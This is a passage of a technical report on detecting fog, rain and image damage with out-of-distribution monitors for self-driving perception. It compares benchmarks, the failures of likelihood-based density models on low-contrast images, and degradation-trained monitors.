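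Real fog was not always harder than artificial fog. On ACDC's foggy images, the larger Grounding DINO network with a flow had an FPR95 of 0.08, and one version of CLIP with a Gaussian mixture reached 0.02. ACDC's validation set has only 100 foggy images, so these rates correspond to about eight and two images, and the difference between them is uncertain. The dataset doesn't record visibility, so its fog can't be placed on the scale used for the artificial fog.

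A monitor's score on rain depends heavily on what the rainy images show. One Grounding DINO monitor recognised essentially all of the artificial rain in Bravo but accepted 35% of the real rain images in ACDC as in-distribution. Bravo's images show drops on the lens, which distort the whole picture, whereas ACDC's mostly show wet roads after rain. Lens flare, another artificial disturbance in front of the scene, had an FPR95 of 0.05.

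### Why the perception model's scores can miss fog

In the benchmark, several scores from one perception model failed to separate fog from clear air, but the results do not show why. A related experiment shows that the model's uncertainty can even change in the wrong direction.

Schmidt and colleagues trained two networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, on clear Cityscapes images. Both label every pixel and estimate their own uncertainty, which the team averaged over each image. This average separated Foggy Cityscapes from clear images with an AUROC of only 0.50 for U3HS and 0.66 for Prior2Former. On streets from the Indian Driving Dataset, U3HS scored 0.10, which means that in about nine out of ten random pairs of an Indian and a German street, it was less uncertain about the Indian street than the familiar German one.

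The researchers blame the averaging, along with uncertainty estimates that suit small unknown objects better than changes across the whole scene. Averaging could hide the effect of fog. For example, a rise in uncertainty of 0.6 on distant cars that cover 1% of the image would be cancelled out by a fall of 0.01 on smooth grey areas that cover 60%, because each changes the average by 0.006. But averaging alone cannot explain the Indian result, because a lower average means the uncertainty was lower in the image overall. Researchers would need to compare the pixels' uncertainties region by region to identify the cause.

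Another explanation is that a model trained on clear streets discards information about fog before any detector can use it. This fits the AUROC of 0.57 that Keser and colleagues obtained with a nearest-neighbour detector. But Schmidt and colleagues obtained 0.85 across three levels of fog by applying a nearest-neighbour score to the features of U3HS, which was also trained only on clear Cityscapes images. They averaged the features over the image and measured the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour. At least one perception model therefore retains usable information about fog. The network, layer or averaging method may explain the difference between the two results, but no experiment has varied these one at a time.

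The energy score's failure may also be specific to the network, since Keser and colleagues tried it on a single DeepLabv3+. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) tested the score on several image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using the same unfamiliar images for each. The AUROC was 0.84 with a ResNet-50 and 0.59 with a larger, more accurate ConvNeXt. These tests used new kinds of image, not fog, but they show how much a score can vary with the network alone.

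GradNorm may succeed because its formula includes the total size of the features, and fog weakens the edges that produce many of them. The score can then fall even if the model stays confident. Measuring the formula's two factors separately in clear and foggy images would test this explanation.

A low detection rate can also have a harmless cause. If a model labels a thinly fogged street correctly and its logits barely change, a score based on those logits has little change to reflect. Such a score is dangerous only when the model's output gets worse and the score stays the same.

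### Whether a monitor detects weather or a different camera

A monitor that compares two datasets may separate them by camera, city or image processing. The Foggy Cityscapes test avoids this because its clear and foggy images come from the same photographs. However, a monitor could still react to traces of the artificial fog itself, such as the unnaturally low noise in distant areas.

In an appendix to their preprint, Keser and colleagues say they fitted the monitor to clear images from ACDC and tested it on clear and bad-weather images from the same dataset. This set-up removes most of the influence of camera and place. The published version describes the Cityscapes set-up for ACDC too, although the results are identical.

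The results fit the appendix better. One DINOv2 monitor accepted 59% of ACDC's foggy images but none of the images from the Indian Driving Dataset, for which Cityscapes was the reference. If Cityscapes had also been the reference for ACDC, the monitor should have easily flagged those images because of the Swiss camera and streets.

Schmidt and colleagues compared ACDC directly with Cityscapes, and their Gaussian mixture monitor reached an AUROC of 0.999. It also reached 0.999 on A2D2, a German driving dataset that they included as a minor change of setting, but 0.985 on Cityscapes images with artificial fog at 150 m visibility. A different camera and different towns were enough for almost perfect separation, so the ACDC result is weak evidence that the monitor detects weather.

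Lost and Found raises a similar concern. Its images come from the same country as those in Cityscapes and a similar camera, but they show different streets. A monitor could react to the type of street and be scored as if it had detected a small box on it. The painted-in objects control for this because the rest of the street is unchanged. Grounding DINO with a flow did even better on those images, although the generative model may have left traces that made the objects easier to detect.

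The threshold is another weak point. The preprint describes setting it with a few familiar and a few unfamiliar images, a step the published version omits. If the unfamiliar images show fog, the designers have already anticipated fog, and they would have no equivalent images for smog. This step does not affect the reported AUROC and FPR95 values, because AUROC needs no threshold and FPR95 sets it on clear images alone. A deployed monitor could also set its threshold on clear images alone and accept a fixed rate of false alarms.

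Choosing the monitor also uses information about the test conditions. The team combined 19 versions of the four pretrained networks with five scoring methods to make 95 monitors, and its main tables list the best two versions of each network. No single monitor was best everywhere, so an engineer preparing for a condition the tables don't cover would not know which one to install. Grounding DINO with a flow was best on artificial fog. On ACDC's rain, a version of CLIP with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training features, had an FPR95 of 0.14, compared with 0.35 for the larger Grounding DINO network with a flow.

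Keser and colleagues also checked whether unfamiliar images cause more errors. They used the Grounding DINO monitor to rank images from the Indian Driving Dataset by familiarity, then tested DeepLabv3+ on them. With a ResNet-50 backbone, its mean intersection over union was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter, so the ranking provides some information about errors. But the monitor would be of little use as an alarm there, because at the usual threshold it flagged essentially every Indian image. The experiment did not include fog.

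### Benchmarks with different results

Another benchmark, from April 2026, tested nine detectors on simulated and real driving images, with three artificial weather effects and four adversarial attacks (small pixel changes designed to mislead a model). Distance-based detectors did best overall, closely followed by density-based ones. Detectors that flag an image when they fail to reconstruct it were less reliable, as were those based on generative adversarial networks, which learn by producing artificial images.

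This appears to contradict the poor nearest-neighbour result in the table above, but "distance-based" describes only the scoring step. Keser and colleagues also measured the similarity of CLIP features to the training average, which is a kind of distance. One version had an FPR95 of about 0.15 in the denser fog, compared with 0.88 for the nearest-neighbour score on DeepLabv3+ features. The ranking of scoring methods can therefore reverse when the features change.

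The two benchmarks agree better on reconstruction methods. An autoencoder learns to compress an image and rebuild it. Keser and colleagues fitted density models to the compressed features of several autoencoders trained on Cityscapes. On Bravo's rain images, every combination of autoencoder and density model accepted more than 80% of the unfamiliar images as familiar. Density models of raw pixels have a further weakness, since they can rate low-contrast images as highly typical.

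*On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* (2024), a study from Johannes Kepler University Linz, tested detectors against ageing image sensors, dirty lenses, bad weather and motion blur, and found weaknesses in every method. Even changes to single pixels could noticeably alter a detector's performance.

That result is compatible with a perfect score on artificial fog, because the two studies measure different things. An AUROC for fog against clear air measures how well the monitor separates two sets of clean images. The Linz study shows that small defects, like those a real camera develops, can disturb a detector's results. A monitor may therefore pass the fog test with a new camera and do worse after a few years on the road.

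Schmidt and colleagues found, by contrast, that their Gaussian mixture was not sensitive enough to small pixel defects. It detected white blocks reliably only once they covered about 0.7% of the image, which is a square about 120 pixels wide in a full-size Cityscapes photograph. A detector can thus be too sensitive to some defects and miss others, but neither study tested both kinds of sensitivity on the same set of detectors.

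Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to Lost and Found to study fog and new objects together. The table compares how well their Gaussian mixture recognised fog on that dataset and on Cityscapes.

| Visibility | AUROC, foggy Cityscapes | AUROC, foggy Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 300 m | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 150 m | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The paper does not specify which images served as the familiar set for Lost and Found, but they were probably the clear versions of the same photographs. If they had been Cityscapes images, the difference in streets would have made the foggy images easier to detect, and the monitor's scores should have been higher than on Cityscapes. They were lower. If the clear versions were used, the monitor already rated the clear Lost and Found streets as somewhat unusual, so the fog stood out less. A monitor in a car that leaves its training cities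 would have the same difficulty.

The two papers seem to define FPR95 differently. Schmidt and colleagues report 0.84, 0.45 and 0.07 for the three fog levels on Cityscapes, which average 0.45, but 0.64 for all three levels together. If they had fixed the threshold on clear images and used equal numbers of images at each fog level, the combined figure would equal the average, as it does for AUROC. They probably set the threshold to catch 95% of foggy images and counted false alarms on clear ones, so only the AUROC values are safe to compare between the papers.

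### Whether a detector should flag fog at all

All these tests reward a detector for flagging fog, but "full-spectrum" benchmarks count a familiar street in fog as in-distribution and penalise a detector that flags it.

Whether fog counts as OOD can greatly change a detector's AUROC. Suppose a monitor always gives familiar clear street scenes the lowest novelty scores, clear scenes with a new object higher scores, and foggy scenes the highest. If both fog and new objects count as OOD, its AUROC is a perfect 1. If fog counts as in-distribution instead, and the familiar scenes are half clear and half foggy, the same scores give an AUROC of 0.5, because each scene with a new object scores above every familiar clear scene but below every foggy one.

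*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* adopts the full-spectrum view and proposes a detector, DART, that adjusts to the weather. DART keeps a running average of the features of inputs it considers familiar and another for those it considers unfamiliar. If d_F and d_U are a new image's distances from the two averages, its familiarity score is

S = 1 − d_F/(d_F + d_U).

An image at distance 2 from the familiar average and 6 from the unfamiliar one scores 0.75. When fog arrives, both averages move with the incoming images, so the score can keep separating new objects from familiar ones. In tests on ImageNet classes with artificial corruptions, DART's AUROC was at least nine percentage points above that of earlier methods.

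In the main tests, half the images in every batch were unfamiliar, but most frames from a car contain nothing new. DART updates its averages by dividing each batch into two groups, even if every object in it is familiar. At the edge of a fog bank, it could separate clear images from foggy ones instead of familiar from unfamiliar. Even when it works as intended, it adapts to fog, so it gives no warning that visibility has dropped.

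A car needs to detect both unfamiliar objects ahead and weather that makes its perception unreliable, because it might steer around an object but should slow down for fog. Keser and colleagues use a single score, which does not distinguish the two. Schmidt and colleagues use separate detectors, one that marks unknown objects pixel by pixel and one that scores the whole image for changes such as weather.

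On the foggy Lost and Found images, Prior2Former's average precision for unknown obstacles rose slightly, from 67% in clear air to 70% at 150 m visibility, while U3HS's fell from 56% to 50%. For at least one network, then, finding new objects regardless of the weather is a realistic goal in moderate fog, and the full-spectrum standard suits that task.

A better standard for the weather detector is how much the fog harms perception. Schmidt and colleagues argue that missing light fog matters little. Prior2Former's mean intersection over union on Cityscapes was 75.8% at 600 m visibility, 73.6% at 300 m and 68.5% at 150 m, and their monitor detected the fog better as it thickened. They report correlations above 0.9 in magnitude between the two measures. However, with only three fog levels, correlations this strong can easily arise by chance, and almost any two quantities that change steadily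 with fog would be this strongly correlated.

The physics supports the point about light fog. In the earlier example, the stopping distance from 100 km/h was 97 m. At 600 m visibility, about 62% of the light from an object that far away still reaches the camera, compared with 14% at 150 m visibility. But mean intersection over union is calculated from pixels, and a distant pedestrian covers very few of them. Testing whether a missed fog warning is harmless would require counting the pedestrians that the perception model misses within the car's stopping distance.

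## Density models that rate low-contrast images as normal

Keser and colleagues fitted their density models to features from pretrained networks. It is simpler to fit a density model directly to pixels, which requires neither labels nor a second network. A 2018 experiment showed that such a model can rate unfamiliar images as more typical than its own training data. The images it rates highest tend to be smooth and low in contrast, and fog makes street scenes smoother and reduces their contrast.

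### Likelihood as a familiarity score

A generative model of images learns the distribution that its training images came from. For any image x, it can compute or estimate a density p(x), which researchers call the image's likelihood. Training adjusts the model to maximize the average of log p(x) over the training images.

A probability density must integrate to 1 over all possible images, so a model cannot raise it everywhere at once. An image unlike the training data should therefore get a low density, and a monitor could flag any image whose density falls below a threshold. Bishop proposed this in 1994, according to *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018). The idea is attractive for fog and smog because the model needs only images of good conditions, so nobody has to list the bad ones in advance.

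Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D.

D is the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for a 32 × 32 pixel colour image. The result is roughly the number of bits per value that a compression program built on the model would need, compared with 8 in the raw image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

### House numbers that looked more typical than the training data

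Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow that works directly on pixels, on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and trucks. They then used it to compute likelihoods for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They also trained a Glow model on FashionMNIST, which shows items of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

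| Glow trained on | Bits per dimension, new images of the same kind | Bits per dimension, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The house numbers needed 1.075 fewer bits per value, or about 3,300 fewer bits per image. A typical house number therefore had a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A monitor that flags low likelihoods usually rates the photographs as more anomalous than the house numbers, which is the wrong order. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured its AUROC at 0.083, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

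Two other models had the same fault as Glow: PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and a variational autoencoder, which generates images from a short code. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would not have helped either.

The effect did not occur in reverse, since Glow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, as a monitor would require. Under the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, a uniform mid-grey image needed only 0.589 bits per dimension, while random pixels needed 15.773. A camera in fog thick enough to hide everything would record something close to the uniform image, apart from sensor noise.

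### The variance explanation and the greying test

To explain the result, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated log p by its slope and curvature around an average image. If the training set P and the unfamiliar set Q have the same average image, the slope term cancels and the gap between their average log-likelihoods is roughly

E_Q[log p] − E_P[log p] ≈ ½ Tr{H(Σ_Q − Σ_P)}.

H contains the second derivatives of log p at the average image, Σ_Q and Σ_P describe how much the pixels vary within each set, and Tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries. Around a peak of the density, H is negative, so a set that varies less than the training data gets a higher likelihood.

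For a simplified Glow, in which the correction for stretching is the same for every image, the gap becomes

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ².

Each term covers one colour channel, and its number is the amount by which CIFAR-10's variance in that channel exceeds that of the house numbers, summed over all pixels. The α values depend on the trained weights, and σ² is the variance of the flow's normal distribution. Because the α values are squared, the gap cannot be negative whatever the weights, and the simplified Glow did rate the house numbers higher. The ordinary Glow is harder to analyse because its stretching correction varies from image to image. In the experiment, this correction was the term that raised the house numbers' ratings.

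If this explanation is right, reducing an image's contrast should raise its likelihood. The team tested this by moving the pixel values of both sets towards 128, the middle of the 0 to 255 scale, and the likelihood of both rose. Greying an image this way is equivalent to applying the fog equation with the same transmission at every pixel and a mid-grey airlight.

### A toy calculation for fog

Real airlight is usually brighter than mid-grey, so fog shifts the average brightness as well as reducing the contrast. The illustrative calculation below uses a single normal distribution fitted to the pixels of clear images, which is a much simpler model than Glow.

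Suppose these pixels have mean m and variance s². Uniform fog turns a pixel x into tx + (1 − t)A. The expected squared distance from m is s² in clear air, and in fog it is

t²s² + (1 − t)²(A − m)².

The expected log-likelihood rises if this distance shrinks, which happens when

(1 + t)s² > (1 − t)(A − m)².

With s = 0.25, which is about the spread of CIFAR-10's pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and t = 0.37, the left side is 0.086. If the airlight is 0.3 above the mean, the right side is 0.057 and the likelihood rises, but if it is 0.4 above, the right side is 0.101 and the likelihood falls. Both cases are plausible, since for a street with a mean brightness of 0.4, the average airlights Mohamed and Huang estimated from real fog, 0.64 and 0.85, are 0.24 and 0.45 above the mean.

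Even with bright airlight, thin fog raises the likelihood before thick fog lowers it. With the airlight 0.4 above the mean, the likelihood peaks at t = 0.72 and returns to its clear-air level at t = 0.44. If everything in view were 50 m away, those values would correspond to visibilities of about 450 m and 180 m. A monitor that flags low likelihoods would then rate the foggy street as more normal than the same street in clear air until visibility fell below about 180 m.

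The toy model treats each pixel separately, but image models also learn how neighbouring pixels relate. Fog multiplies the difference between two neighbouring pixels at the same distance by t, however bright the airlight is. Under a normal distribution fitted to clear-air differences, this raises the expected log-likelihood of each difference by (1 − t²)/2, or 0.43 at t = 0.37. A model that relies mostly on neighbouring pixels could therefore rate fog as typical even where the single-pixel calculation predicts a fall in likelihood. Real fog does not reduce sensor noise, so noise would weaken the effect.

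### Simple images or predictable neighbours

Serrà and colleagues argue that the likelihood mostly reflects how complex an image is. They measured complexity by each image's file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between that size and the log-likelihood was below −0.9 across a dozen datasets. In a more controlled test, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until the whole image was one colour. The log-likelihood rose at every step.

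Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, accept that pattern but say it doesn't explain why flows behave this way. They attribute the behaviour to the layers of the flow, which rescale and shift half of the values using the other half. When the values are pixels, the two halves often form a checkerboard, so the layer can predict each pixel from its neighbours. If the prediction is accurate, only a small remainder is left, and the layer can add to the log-likelihood by stretching it strongly without pushing it far from the centre of the normal distribution.

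Neighbouring pixels resemble each other in almost any picture, so a flow can predict pixels from their neighbours even in kinds of images it has never trained on. A flow trained on clothing predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits well. Kirichenko and colleagues then added a narrow layer to the predicting networks so that they could no longer just copy local detail. With this change, the flow trained on clothing rated clothing above digits. The same change reduced the problem in a flow trained on celebrity faces, but that flow still rated house numbers slightly above faces.

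The two accounts are compatible, since an image with large even patches is easy to compress and its pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours. Both suggest that fog should raise the likelihood, because it flattens texture and weakens edges.

Kirichenko and colleagues want the likelihood to depend on which objects an image shows. For example, a good density would still give human faces a high value after slight changes in brightness or a little added noise. This would help a car detect unfamiliar objects. But fog on a familiar street does not change the objects, so a density that ignored appearance completely would give no warning.

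### Corrections to the likelihood

One remedy is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, base this on a property of high-dimensional distributions. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but there is so little volume near the centre that random draws almost always land about 55 units away, in a thin shell called the typical set. Likewise, a plain grey image can have a very high density and still be one the model would practically never generate.

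The test takes M images and flags them together if

|−(1/M) Σ log p(x_i) − h| > ε,

where h is the average of −log p over familiar images and ε is the tolerance. The 2019 paper reports that it caught the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult pairs. Kirichenko and colleagues object that inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar. This is less of a problem for fog, which usually lasts for many frames, although consecutive frames are so similar that thirty of them contain much less information than thirty separate photographs.

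A more serious weakness is that an unfamiliar image can have an ordinary likelihood. In *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020), doubling the contrast of the house-number images made their likelihoods coincide with those of CIFAR-10, and the typicality test failed. Fog could have the same effect without anyone editing the image. In the toy calculation with bright airlight, the average likelihood at t = 0.44 is the same as in clear air.

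Another remedy, described by Serrà and colleagues, is a likelihood ratio that Ren and others proposed in 2019. It compares the main model with a second one trained on randomly altered images, which is meant to capture only background statistics, such as the share of black pixels around a digit. Subtracting the second model's log-likelihood from the main model's should leave the part that depends on the objects. This could backfire for fog, because the ratio is designed to remove low-level effects and fog is one. If fog raises both log-likelihoods by the same amount, the ratio does not change.

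The complexity correction is also a ratio, with an ordinary compression program as the second model:

S = −log₂ p(x)/D − L(x).

L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension, and a higher S means a less familiar image. With Glow, the correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. Gains were smaller for images closer to the training data. For CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736. With PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the correction lowered the AUROC for one dataset from 0.642 to 0.589.

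None of those datasets showed fog, and the formula alone does not determine whether fog would raise or lower S. Suppose a clear street needs 3.4 bits under the model and 3.6 under the compressor, so S is −0.2. In fog the model might need 2.6 bits. If the compressor then needs 2.5, S rises to 0.1, which the monitor could use to detect the fog. If the compressor needs 2.9, S falls to −0.3 and the foggy street is rated more familiar than the clear one.

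### From small test images to fog

The likelihood results so far come from images without fog. CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with added corruptions, includes both fog and reduced contrast. Its fog is a random cloud pattern laid over the picture, regardless of how far away objects are. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) tested a diffusion model on these images. Such a model learns to remove noise step by step, and the likelihood it assigns to an image can be computed by following the process in reverse. They also used the model to classify images by picking the label under which each image was most likely.

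The model classified 95% of clean images correctly and needed 3.11 bits per dimension, fewer than Glow. Its average accuracy across all corruptions fell to 76%. If fog lowers accuracy and raises likelihood, as the greying test suggests it might, a monitor's familiarity score would rise while the model's output got worse.

The same study suggests that contrast is only part of the explanation. When the team blended pairs of photographs, the results generally received lower likelihoods than the originals, even though averaging two unrelated images reduces contrast. A blend contains the edges of both pictures, which makes its pixels harder to predict. The explanations based on complexity and neighbouring pixels therefore fit this result better than the one based on variance. Fog reduces contrast without adding edges, so the result is consistent with the expectation that fog raises the likelihood.

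That expectation is inferred from tests on tiny images without fog. A full-size street scene contains sensor noise, a large area of sky, and fog that thickens with distance, and any of these could change the size or even the direction of the effect.

### Newer density models

Better generative models still have this bias. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) found that rectified flows, which learn to turn noise into images along nearly straight paths, also assign higher likelihoods to simpler held-out images.

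Some recent detectors use the gradient of log p instead of its value. The gradient describes how the density would change if the pixels changed slightly, and diffusion models estimate it directly. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, combine it with the gradient of a classifier's output f:

T(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x).

Δf measures the curvature of the output. The second term is large when moving the image in the direction that makes it more typical would also change the classifier's output. The detector is therefore meant to react only to shifts that matter for the task.

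This gave only modest results on CIFAR-10-C. The table also includes ODIN (the adjusted softmax score from the street-scene benchmark) and the Mahalanobis distance, which is equivalent to fitting normal distributions to the classifier's features.

| Detector | AUROC, fog | AUROC, reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|
| TASTE | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| ODIN | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.53 | 0.58 |

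ODIN, which uses no density model, did best on both. But it reached only 0.59 on the foggy streets in Keser and colleagues' benchmark, so its lead here may not hold in a car.

Kozyra and Reinert also tried the length of the density gradient as a score without the classifier. Its AUROC averaged 0.64 over all the corruptions, slightly above the full method's 0.62. On different kinds of image, such as house numbers and textures, its AUROC was 0.45, worse than guessing, while the full method reached 0.76. A score that helps detect corrupted images can be useless for detecting new content, as GradNorm was for painted-in objects.

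Fitting the density to features instead of pixels avoids some of these problems, but the choice of features matters. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) fitted flows to features from a ResNet and tested them on everyday photographs with a mixture of artificial corruptions. At the mildest of five corruption levels, every flow had an AUROC of about 0.50. At the strongest, a flow fitted to the network's early layers reached 0.74, compared with 0.62 for the late layers. Early layers respond to edges and texture, so they probably retain more information about image damage.

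These results are far below the near-perfect fog detection of Grounding DINO with a flow. Becker and colleagues suggest that averaging each feature over the whole image, which makes the density easier to fit, discards too much information. The familiar images may also matter, because everyday photographs already vary widely in sharpness, lighting and contrast, so mild damage stands out less among them than light fog does among clear German streets.

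## A monitor trained on artificial image damage

Becker and colleagues fitted the flows to ResNet features as a comparison for their own monitor. The flows learned only from clean images, while the monitor also learns from clean photographs that the researchers have blurred, compressed or otherwise damaged. The monitor is a small extra network, called a head, attached to an object detector. It learns to group images by kind of damage, and the researchers call this arrangement a degradation manifold.

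### How the monitor learns about damage

The researchers make each training pair by applying the same sequence of damage to two different clean photographs. A sequence contains at most one operation from each of seven groups: blur, noise, compression, brightness, colour, spatial distortion, and sharpness or contrast. For example, a photograph of a street and one of a kitchen might both be blurred and then compressed, though the strength of each step can differ.

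The head takes features from several layers of the detector and converts each image into a vector of length 1, called an embedding. A contrastive loss trains the head to give the two images in a pair similar embeddings and all other images different ones. The paired images usually share little except their damage, so the head has to match them by damage rather than by scene.

For each image, the loss compares the image's similarity to its partner with its similarity to each of the 22 other images in the batch. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 for the partner and 0.8 for each of the others. At a temperature of 0.1, a common setting for this loss, the partner gets 11% of the weight, so the loss is high. If training lowers the other similarities to 0.5, the partner's share rises to 71% and the loss falls.

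Some of the 22 others are deliberately difficult. To make these, the researchers cut out the middle of each damaged image and enlarge it to full size, which keeps much of the content but loses resolution. The head must give the enlarged version a different embedding from the original, so it has to learn fine differences in sharpness.

Halfway through training, the researchers start to keep a running average of the embeddings of clean images. This average is the clean-image prototype μ. The warning score of a new image with embedding z is its cosine distance from the prototype:

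S = 1 − z · μ.

An image whose embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the prototype scores 0.05, and one with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.40. To set the threshold, an engineer chooses an acceptable false alarm rate and uses a set of clean validation images to find the score that produces it. This requires no images of fog, but a change of camera may require a new threshold.

The detector stays unchanged because the two tasks conflict. A detector should find a car whether or not the image is blurred, while the monitor has to react to the blur. Training the detector's own layers on the damage task alone sharply reduced its detection performance, and training them on both tasks together still reduced it, but by less. The monitor is a separate head that adds 0.67 milliseconds to the detector's 4.87-millisecond pass on a fast graphics card.

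### Results on damaged photographs

The main test used everyday photographs from COCO, a large object-detection dataset, with a mixture of artificial damage applied at five strengths. The types of damage came from a different collection than those used in training, although both collections include blur, noise and compression. The table shows how well several monitors separated damaged images from clean ones.

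| Monitor | AUROC, mildest damage | AUROC, strongest damage |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation manifold | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Classifier trained on clean and damaged images | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| BRISQUE, an image-quality score | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Nearest neighbour on detector features | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Activation histograms of detector features | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Uncertainty about object classes (Faster R-CNN) | 0.55 | 0.78 |
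| Confidence in the detected boxes (RetinaNet) | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The detectors' own confidence and uncertainty were barely better than guessing at detecting mild damage. The classifier in the second row used the same detector features and damaged training images as the manifold, but learned only to label images clean or damaged. Most of the manifold's advantage at the mildest level therefore comes from training on damaged images, and the contrastive method adds a few points.

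With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images, the manifold missed 26% of the images with the mildest damage and 9% of those with the strongest.

The monitor did not always recognise the kinds of damage it was trained on. Its training included changes in brightness, yet its AUROC for darkened images was about 0.5 at four of five strengths. This may again be because lighting varies so much in everyday photographs.

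This version of the monitor easily recognised artificial fog, with an AUROC of about 0.99 at every strength. It had not been trained on fog, but it had been trained on changes in contrast, which fog resembles.

### Real fog, snow and rain

Real weather was harder for the monitor to detect. Becker and colleagues tested it on three driving datasets, treating clear-weather images from each as familiar. They then retrained it with artificial weather effects included.

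| Dataset and condition | AUROC without artificial weather | AUROC with artificial weather |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog, dense fog | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| DSERT-RoLL, dense fog | 0.910 | 0.973 |
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy snow | 0.689 | 0.719 |
| DSERT-RoLL, heavy snow | 0.853 | 0.953 |
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy rain | 0.788 | 0.867 |
| DSERT-RoLL, heavy rain | 0.642 | 0.813 |
| BDD100K, heavy rain | 0.650 | 0.885 |

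Training on artificial weather helped in every case. But without it, results on the two sets of dense fog differed by about 14 points, which was more than the training gained on either set. A figure for "dense fog" from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to results on another.

Assuming normal distributions, as in the earlier calculation, a threshold that accepts 95% of clear images would miss about 72% of foggy images at an AUROC of 0.774, 65% at 0.815 and 14% at 0.973. These estimates are rough. For the mildest COCO damage, the same calculation gives a miss rate of 47%, but the monitor actually missed 26% of images.

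The largest gains were for rain, even though the collection of artificial weather contains only fog, frost, snow and spatter. Spatter imitates drops on the lens, so exposure to it may have helped the monitor with rain, a related condition.

The benchmark covers only obvious bad weather. The researchers removed doubtful rain images by hand and left out DSERT-RoLL's light snow and light rain because the boundary with normal conditions was too ambiguous. In a separate test, the AUROC for light snow rose from 0.51 to 0.81 with artificial weather, and for light rain from 0.60 to 0.78. Leaving out light snow and rain gives a cleaner test, but bad weather is often still mild when a car meets it, and an early warning would give the car more time to slow down.

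### How far exposure reaches

Training a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs is an older idea. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained image classifiers further on a large, varied collection of pictures outside their classes. Their loss adds a term for these outliers to the ordinary classification loss:

loss = (error on labelled images) + λ · (distance from an even split on outliers).

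The second term rewards the classifier for spreading its confidence evenly over all classes when the input is an outlier. The researchers set λ to 0.5 for vision tasks, then tested the classifiers on kinds of outlier that had not appeared in training. The average AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.98 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and from 0.65 to 0.92 for one trained on a small version of ImageNet. A house-number classifier exposed to ordinary photographs got better at detecting emojis as outliers.

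Exposure also reduced the likelihood problem in models of raw pixels. For a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers rose from 0.16 to 0.76.

When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of the training images as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. This seems to contradict the success of the degradation manifold, but the two experiments differ in variety and purpose. The manifold trains on many combinations of damage and is tested mostly on other damage, while Hendrycks and colleagues wanted their classifiers to recognise new kinds of image. Their experiments also suggest that variety matters more than quantity. Exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to 30 outside classes worked better than using ten, but going from 30 to 50 made almost no difference.

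Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, measured how well a classifier trained to detect one change in images detects others. Their method starts with known ordinary images and an unlabelled mixture of ordinary and changed ones. It labels the most and least typical images in the mixture, extends those labels to similar images, and trains a classifier on the result. The table gives the AUROC for ImageNet photographs when the classifier was tested on a different change from the one in its training.

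| Change in training | Newly collected photographs | Paintings, sketches and other renderings | Artificial damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial damage | 0.63 | 0.71 | – |
| AI-generated images | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Newly collected photographs | – | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Training on artificial damage helped least with detecting other changes. Training on the wrong change may even be worse than training on none. Among more than two dozen detectors that had seen no changed images, the best reached 0.87 on the renderings and 0.86 on artificial damage, higher than any classifier in the table. These comparisons are not exact, because the detectors used different features and the best one could be picked only after seeing the results.

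A monitor trained on artificial weather may work well on real rain but badly on some other change, so engineers have to test it on each kind of change. Smog is harder to test because they may have no images of it.

### Generated weather as training data

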